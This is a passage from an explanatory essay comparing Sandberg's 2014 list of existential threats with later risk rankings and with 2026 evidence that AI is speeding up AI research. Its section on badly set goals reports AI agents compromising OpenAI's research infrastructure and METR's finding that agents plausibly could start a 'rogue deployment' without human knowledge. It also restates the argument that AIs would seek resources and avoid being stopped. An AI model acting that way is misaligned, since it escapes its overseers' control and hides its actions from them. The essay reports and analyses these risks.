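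Häggström makes the stronger argument about the word "intelligence", but his concession matters more for real systems. AIXI and the paperclip maximiser have a single fixed goal because their inventors defined them that way. It is an open question whether the AI systems that companies train have a goal like that.

### Could it happen quickly?

The blog Future and Cosmos, responding to the article in July 2014, gave superintelligence "almost no chance" in the foreseeable future. It argued that superintelligence would need several more decades of Moore's law, under which computing power doubles every 18 months, but a chip expert had predicted that the law would fail by 2020. Superintelligence would also need software billions of times more powerful, and software was improving by no more than about 10% a year. At that rate, a billionfold improvement would take more than 200 years.

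Neither rate settles the matter. Sandberg had already pointed out that computing power can keep growing even if single chips improve more slowly, because software can run on more computers. The 10% figure describes software that humans write, but the question is what happens when software starts to help write it. In *AI-kapplöpningen definierar vår framtid* ("The AI race defines our future"), an essay of November 2026 for the Swedish engineering academy IVA, Sandberg recalls that within a few years language models went from completing lines of code to writing and testing whole programs. Superintelligence has not arrived, but the judgement "almost no chance" now looks far too confident.

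Jebari and Lundborg (2018) make a better objection in *The intelligence explosion revisited*. They distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for instance with technology. Human techne has improved enormously over historical time, while human intelligence has hardly changed. Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence. A machine whose techne was growing would therefore overtake some people long before others, and Jebari and Lundborg expect a long transition during which human organisations could keep control.

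Much of the human advantage over apes comes from tools and knowledge built up over many generations, which weakens the comparison with apes. But an AI system can use those tools and that knowledge without having to build them up again. A long transition up to human level is also weak evidence of how fast progress would be afterwards, when machines could do the research themselves.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, reported that the company's research staff were using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work. People still set the priorities, and more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention. The November sequel, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026), estimated that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks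 unaided in October, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models. Jebari and Lundborg would predict roughly this unevenness, but the rate of unaided completion doubled in seven months, which does not suggest a slow transition.

The best evidence on progress, as distinct from completed tasks, comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. Growth in computing power did not explain the difference, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance.

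These numbers are uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. Most of the tasks had clear answers, so progress on messier work may differ. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks too. Outsiders therefore cannot check the part of the assessment most relevant to an intelligence explosion.

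In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimates how much AI would have to multiply researchers' labour to double the rate of progress. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment. Progress comes from computing power and better software. If each had supplied half of it, and computing power kept growing at its old rate, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Cotra uses a range of two to three. Improving software requires researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these matter equally, output rises with the square root of labour, so AI would have to multiply labour by four to nine. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra makes a very uncertain guess of about ten.

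Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelve times. The match is weaker support than it seems, because METR (2026) had warned in a May review of an Anthropic risk report that people struggle to give calibrated answers to questions like this.

Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But self-improvement becomes explosive only if each round speeds up research by more than the remaining problems get harder. The evidence from 2026 shows that AI is speeding up AI research, which was speculation in 2014, but it does not show that the process has passed that threshold.

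Even a true explosion in software would meet limits outside the computer. In the Future of Life Institute Podcast's *What Happens After Superintelligence?*, Sandberg observes that a ship does not sail faster because whoever ordered its cargo is very smart. New data centres take years to build, and new machines need testing and approval. These limits would slow the growth of the power gap, but they would do less to restrain a system that could get its way through existing computers and people.

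### Have badly set goals become a real problem?

Sandberg worried about explaining human values to a machine. Developers no longer try to write those values down in full. They train models on vast amounts of human text and then reward the behaviour they want, so today's models can discuss ethics fluently. The difficulty now is making sure that a model acts on good goals, rather than describing those goals to it. The AIXI example still partly applies, because the behaviour that earns a reward may differ from what the model's designers intended.

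In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It temporarily shut down a service that it used for training, and it paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks while it tightened security. OpenAI's September report does not explain what the agents were trying to do, so the incident is better evidence of weak control than of bad goals. For its *Progress Report* (2026), which covers March to June, METR studied internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded that agents inside these companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", in which they would run autonomously without human knowledge. This is far from a threat to humanity, but it means that the worry about goals now applies to existing software as well as to a thought experiment.

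METR's view of the danger from automated research also changed during the year. In May it agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Anthropic's models causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. In November it still judged the risk from the models of mid-July to be low, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

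Sandberg's complaint that hardly anyone looks into safety is out of date, at least as he stated it. Independent evaluators now examine unreleased models, and developers publish reports on the risks. It is unclear whether this is enough. OpenAI writes that it does not yet know how to reach full recursive self-improvement safely, and that it cannot assume safety work will keep pace. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called on AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

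### What Sandberg thinks now

In the IVA essay, Sandberg argues that using AI in AI research is bringing recursive self-improvement "ever closer". He cites Anthropic's figures, which show AI leading 1% of the company's research projects in January 2026 and 26% in August. He adds that this does not make the results massively better, since it is easy to write unnecessary and inefficient code.

The essay also supplies the step missing from the 2014 article. Sandberg recalls that he and others came to see recursive self-improvement as extremely dangerous through discussions among futurists in the 1990s and later at FHI. They reasoned that an AI might have any goal, that most goals would give it reasons to acquire resources and avoid being stopped, and that most would be very harmful to humanity if pursued far enough. He now considers a "winner takes all" outcome one of the more likely serious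 scenarios. Companies and governments that believe they must win the race have a strong motive to go faster, even if that makes AI less safe. The essay therefore emphasizes the people directing the machines more than the article did.

Two months earlier, the host of *Anders Sandberg om allt du behöver veta om AI 2026* (2026), from the Swedish security podcast IT-säkerhetspodden, had described him as not worried about AI and as seeing its problems as solvable. That description is compatible with the essay, because a problem can be solvable and still very dangerous if people rush. Sandberg also sees a risk that solving the technical problem would not remove. On the Future of Life Institute Podcast, he warned that even fairly safe AI might "shake the world apart" if it made people better at doing things without making them better at coordinating.

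## How does its order compare with rankings made before and since?

Sandberg never said his list was a ranking, but other researchers have ranked the same threats, several with numbers. For extinction over the coming century, most put AI at or near the top and nuclear war well below it. Nuclear war comes first mainly in rankings that cover the next few years, or disasters that kill a great many people but not everyone.

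### Two earlier rankings

Bostrom's 2002 paper on existential risks includes all five of Sandberg's threats among eleven possible "bangs", Bostrom's word for sudden disasters that wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth. He ranked these roughly by how likely he thought each was to cause extinction, but offered the order only as a basis for discussion. He put deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first, nuclear war second, badly programmed superintelligence fourth, an engineered pathogen fifth and "something unforeseen" seventh. The possibility that our world is a computer simulation and that someone shuts it down came third.

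If nanotechnology is left out, Bostrom's order of these threats differs from Sandberg's only in putting superintelligence before engineered disease. Bostrom ranked nanotechnology so high because he took self-replicating machines more seriously than Sandberg does. He feared that a malicious person could release bacteria-sized robots to eat the biosphere, and he thought such robots would be considerably easier to build than a defence against them. Sandberg worries more about arms races, which Bostrom treated as a further danger.

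The article puts nuclear war first, but participants in an informal survey that Sandberg helped conduct six years earlier gave it a lower chance of causing extinction than the other three risks they share. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Global Catastrophic Risks Survey*, asked people at an Oxford conference on such risks that July for their best guess at the chance of various disasters before 2100. The median estimates for extinction were 5% for nanotechnology weapons, 5% for superintelligent AI, 2% for an engineered pandemic and 1% for nuclear war, with 19% for extinction from any cause.

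The order in the survey depended on how many deaths the question specified. For disasters that kill at least a million people, the median estimates were 30% for nuclear war, 30% for an engineered pandemic, 25% for nanotechnology weapons and 10% for AI. At a billion deaths, the first three tied at 10% and AI was at 5%. For extinction, AI stayed at 5% while nuclear war fell to 1%. Respondents seem to have thought that an AI capable of killing a billion people would probably kill everyone, but that most nuclear wars would leave survivors.

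Sandberg and Bostrom advised readers to treat the results with caution. They left out blank answers, some of which may have meant zero, so the medians may be too high. They also warned about the availability heuristic and unpacking bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more likely when someone spells out the ways it could happen. People who attend a conference on global catastrophes are also likely to be more worried about them than most people.

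The survey is compatible with what Sandberg wrote about the odds of nuclear war. His main estimate implies a 35% chance of a nuclear war by 2100. If the chance of extinction from nuclear war is 1%, as in the survey, then such a war would have about a 3% chance of killing everyone, which is between the 1% and 10% he mentioned on Reddit.

### Estimates since 2014

Nine months after the article, the Global Challenges Foundation, which works on risks to humanity, published a longer list, *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015). Pamlin and Armstrong thank Sandberg among many others for his input, but he was not an author. For most risks they give two probabilities, usually over 100 years. One is the probability of an "infinite impact", in which everyone dies or civilisation collapses into great suffering and never recovers, which is close to an existential catastrophe.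 The other is the probability of reaching the "infinite threshold", a disaster large enough to set off a chain of events that could end that way.

Pamlin and Armstrong put the chance of nuclear war crossing the threshold at 5% and the chance of it having an infinite impact at 0.005%, so only one such war in 1,000 would have an infinite impact. The figures are 1% and 0.01% for synthetic biology, 0.8% and 0.01% for nanotechnology, and 5% and 0.1% for unknown risks. They give AI a range of 0 to 10% for both, because they assume that an AI able to cross the threshold could also cause an infinite impact. Nuclear war therefore ranks near the top for the chance of crossing the threshold, but last of Sandberg's five for the chance of an infinite impact.

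The two authors call these numbers placeholders, and they deserve little weight. Their 0.005% estimate for nuclear war is 1/200 of the 2008 median, even though it should be higher because it covers permanent collapse as well as extinction. They also note that the only AI estimates came from a small group, many of whom were passionate about the subject.

Toby Ord, a philosopher who also worked at FHI, gave the best-known estimates of the chance of existential catastrophe over the next 100 years in his book *The Precipice* (2020). In a February 2024 talk, *The Precipice Revisited*, he restated them as one in 10 for AI, one in 30 for pandemics, and one in 1,000 each for nuclear war and climate change. His total for all causes was one in six. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), a paper on AI and economic growth, quotes that total as the chance of human extinction by 2100, but Ord's figure is for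 existential catastrophe, which is broader.

Ord rated nuclear war low because he knew of no scientific account of how an all-out war with current arsenals would cause extinction, and no solid account of how it would permanently end civilisation. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* quotes his caveat that the estimates aim only at "the right order of magnitude". His hundredfold gap between AI and nuclear war is large enough to be meaningful at that precision, but his threefold gap between AI and pandemics is too small to settle which ranks first.

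In the 2024 talk, Ord judged that the risk from nuclear war had risen because Russia had invaded Ukraine, the last arms control treaty between Russia and the United States was due to expire in two years, and the funder of about 45% of private work on nuclear peace had pulled out. He thought climate risk had fallen, because emissions were heading for the lower part of the projected range and scientists had become more confident that extreme warming was unlikely. He saw large changes in both directions for pandemics and AI. He gave no new numbers, since none had changed enough to matter after rounding. One of his reasons for hope about AI was that language models were not inherently agents, but that reason is weaker now that companies routinely run them as agents.

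### The forecasting tournament

From June to October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. It recruited 80 experts in relevant fields and 89 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. Participants made forecasts, discussed them in teams, wrote down their reasons and tried to change each other's minds. Nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to reward it, so the organisers instead tested bonuses for persuasive arguments and for predicting what other participants would forecast.

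The organisers defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as a population below 5,000. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 20% chance of catastrophe and a 6% chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9% and 1%.

Both groups rated AI a more likely cause of extinction than nuclear war. The superforecasters' medians were 0.38% for AI and 0.074% for nuclear weapons. AI experts gave AI 3%, and nuclear experts gave nuclear weapons 0.55%. A reader's comparison posted under the institute's announcement lists the superforecasters' figure for engineered pathogens as 0.01%. This is the only numerical extinction estimate here that matches Sandberg's order in placing nuclear war above engineered disease, and it is some evidence against reversing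 that order. For catastrophe, the superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first, at 4%, compared with about 2% for AI.

The experts and superforecasters disagreed most about AI. Their estimates for nuclear weapons were closer, but the gap grew with the severity of the outcome. The experts' estimate was twice the superforecasters' for catastrophe and seven times theirs for extinction. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the two groups disagreed more about nuclear winter than about the chance of a conflict, so the unresolved dispute over soot affects these rankings too.

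Some of the difference may come from who took part. According to comments on the announcement, about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meetup of effective altruists, a movement that has long treated extinction as a priority. Participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This looks like general optimism or pessimism, which would raise or lower a person's estimates more than it would change their order.

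The wording of a question can matter even more. Members of the public gave estimates of extinction risk six orders of magnitude lower when the organisers asked for odds instead of percentages. An institute employee thought the effect was probably weaker among tournament participants, but the tournament did not test this. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that discussion had not materially changed either side's views after four months.

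The answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* shows that both groups underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters by more. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and experts 8.6%, to AI reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad as early as it did, in July 2025. This is only a limited reason to distrust the superforecasters' low figure for AI, because the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions, and accuracy had no correlation with beliefs about long-term risk. In 2030 the institute will score a question on whether Bostrom affirms that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters put the chance at 1% and experts at 9%.

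### The newest numbers

The most recent estimate that covers all causes comes from Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. In March 2026 their mean estimate was a 5% chance of extinction or near-extinction by 2100, and AI accounted for about three of the five percentage points, according to a later revision of *The Economics of p(doom)*.

Other recent work covers AI alone or gives no probabilities. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) cites a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers estimated the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high estimates, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The audience at the Harvard event studied in the paper gave a median of about 50%, but they had chosen to attend. Vermeer's team at RAND gave no probabilities, but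 its judgements favour ranking engineered disease above nuclear war, the reverse of Sandberg's order.

| By whom | What they estimated | Period | Order of Sandberg's five threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | Extinction | None stated | Nanotechnology misuse, nuclear war, superintelligence, engineered pathogen, unforeseen |
| Conference participants, 2008 (Sandberg and Bostrom) | Extinction | To 2100 | Nanotechnology weapons and AI 5%, engineered pandemic 2%, nuclear war 1% |
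| Sandberg, 2014 | Threats to human existence | None stated | Nuclear war, engineered pandemic, superintelligence, nanotechnology, unknown |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Infinite threshold | 100 years | Nuclear war and unknown 5%, synthetic biology 1%, nanotechnology 0.8%; AI 0–10% |
| Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015 | Infinite impact | 100 years | AI 0–10%, unknown 0.1%, synthetic biology and nanotechnology 0.01%, nuclear war 0.005% |
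| Ord, 2020 | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | AI 10%, pandemics 3.3%, nuclear war 0.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Death of over 10% of humanity | To 2100 | Nuclear weapons 4%, AI 2% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | AI 0.38%, nuclear weapons 0.074%, engineered pathogens 0.01% |
| Experts in each field, 2022 | Extinction | To 2100 | AI 3%, nuclear weapons 0.55% |
| Metaculus users, 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction | To 2100 | AI about 3 points of a 5% total |

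The rankings are less independent than they appear in the table. Bostrom, Sandberg, Armstrong and Ord all worked at FHI, and Pamlin and Armstrong thank the other three for their help. The superforecasters are a better check because few of them had ties to effective altruism. Their risk estimates are far lower, but they still rank AI as the most likely cause of extinction.

### Why the orders differ

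Much of the difference comes from the length of time considered. Suppose, for illustration, that nuclear war carried a one in 20,000 risk of extinction every year from 2014 to 2100, while AI carried none until 2050 and one in 1,000 a year after that. Nuclear war would be the greater danger for the first 36 years, but over the whole period the chance of extinction would be about 0.4% from nuclear war and about 5% from AI.

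The superforecasters' answers follow this pattern. They put the chance of extinction by 2030 at 0.001% from nuclear weapons and 0.0001% from AI. By 2100, they judged AI about five times as likely a cause as nuclear weapons. Sandberg's claim that nuclear war was "still" the biggest threat is easier to defend as a statement about 2014 than as a forecast for the century.

The estimates from 2008, 2015 and 2022 all distinguish a very large disaster from human extinction, and in all of them nuclear war ranks much higher as a cause of the former than of the latter. Sandberg's article is about extinction, so the extinction rankings are the fairer test of his list. By that test, nuclear war should not come first unless the period considered is short.

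Nanotechnology has almost disappeared as a separate entry. It ranked first in 2002 and joint first in 2008, but Ord's 2024 talk and the institute's summary of the tournament's main risks both leave it out. The omissions may reflect how little progress there has been towards atomically precise manufacturing, but they don't show that forecasters examined the danger and dismissed it. As late as 2015, Pamlin and Armstrong thought it very unlikely that every possible path to the technology would fail.

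Unknown risks have the opposite problem, because they are easy to list but very hard to estimate. Pamlin and Armstrong's 0.1% puts them above everything on Sandberg's list except AI, but it comes only from experts' best guesses. Subtracting the known risks from the total in the 2008 survey does not work either, because medians from different questions cannot simply be added, and some respondents may have counted a war fought with nanotechnology weapons twice. The separate medians add up to about 17%, if nuclear war counts as part of all wars, so subtraction would leave about two percentage points of the 19% total for everything else.

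### Threats that combine

AI is hard to fit into a list of separate threats because it can also cause the others. Ord warns that language models could help people learn to engineer and release a dangerous pathogen. If such a pathogen killed everyone, AI and biotechnology would both have contributed. Counting the disaster under both inflates the total, while counting it under only one leaves out the other's contribution.

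A broader criticism is that such lists treat each hazard in isolation, although the damage also depends on the state of the society it strikes. Pamlin and Armstrong think none of their twelve risks is likely to lead directly to an infinite impact, but that each could destabilise society and the environment enough for one to follow. They give a global pandemic and a nuclear war the same 5% chance of crossing the threshold, yet consider the war 50 times as likely to end in an infinite impact, because disease leaves infrastructure standing and recovery is easier. Experts at one of their workshops added "global system collapse", in which failures spread through connected economic and political systems. Pamlin and Armstrong could find no estimate of its probability, so it can't be ranked numerically.

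Weak institutions are not on Sandberg's list, but they make several threats worse. Ord observes that countries united against Covid for only a few months before political divisions returned, and that major health agencies performed worse than he had expected. Those weaknesses would matter in an engineered pandemic, no matter how likely its release was. Holt and Beard, in *What are the biggest threats to humanity?*, add that focusing on dramatic endings may lead people to ignore the most serious threats they face today.

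Sandberg allows for some links between threats in his remarks on climate change and on disease after a nuclear winter. But a numbered list cannot show these links, and climate change can look irrelevant because it has no number.

A list is still useful for setting priorities, because much prevention work is specific to one threat. Testing waste water for new diseases, for example, does not reduce the risk of nuclear war. General measures can supplement this work. Participants in the 2008 survey recommended fewer nuclear weapons and earlier detection of threats, but also refuges, stronger societies and preparation for whole categories of disaster.

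Even so, the most probable threat does not necessarily deserve the most money. After the tournament, its organisers asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among the risks, and both groups gave AI the largest share. Asked to divide $50 billion in a world that spent nothing on prevention, the superforecasters gave the most to nuclear risk. They may have thought that AI risk was underfunded at existing levels of spending, which a ranking by probability would not show.
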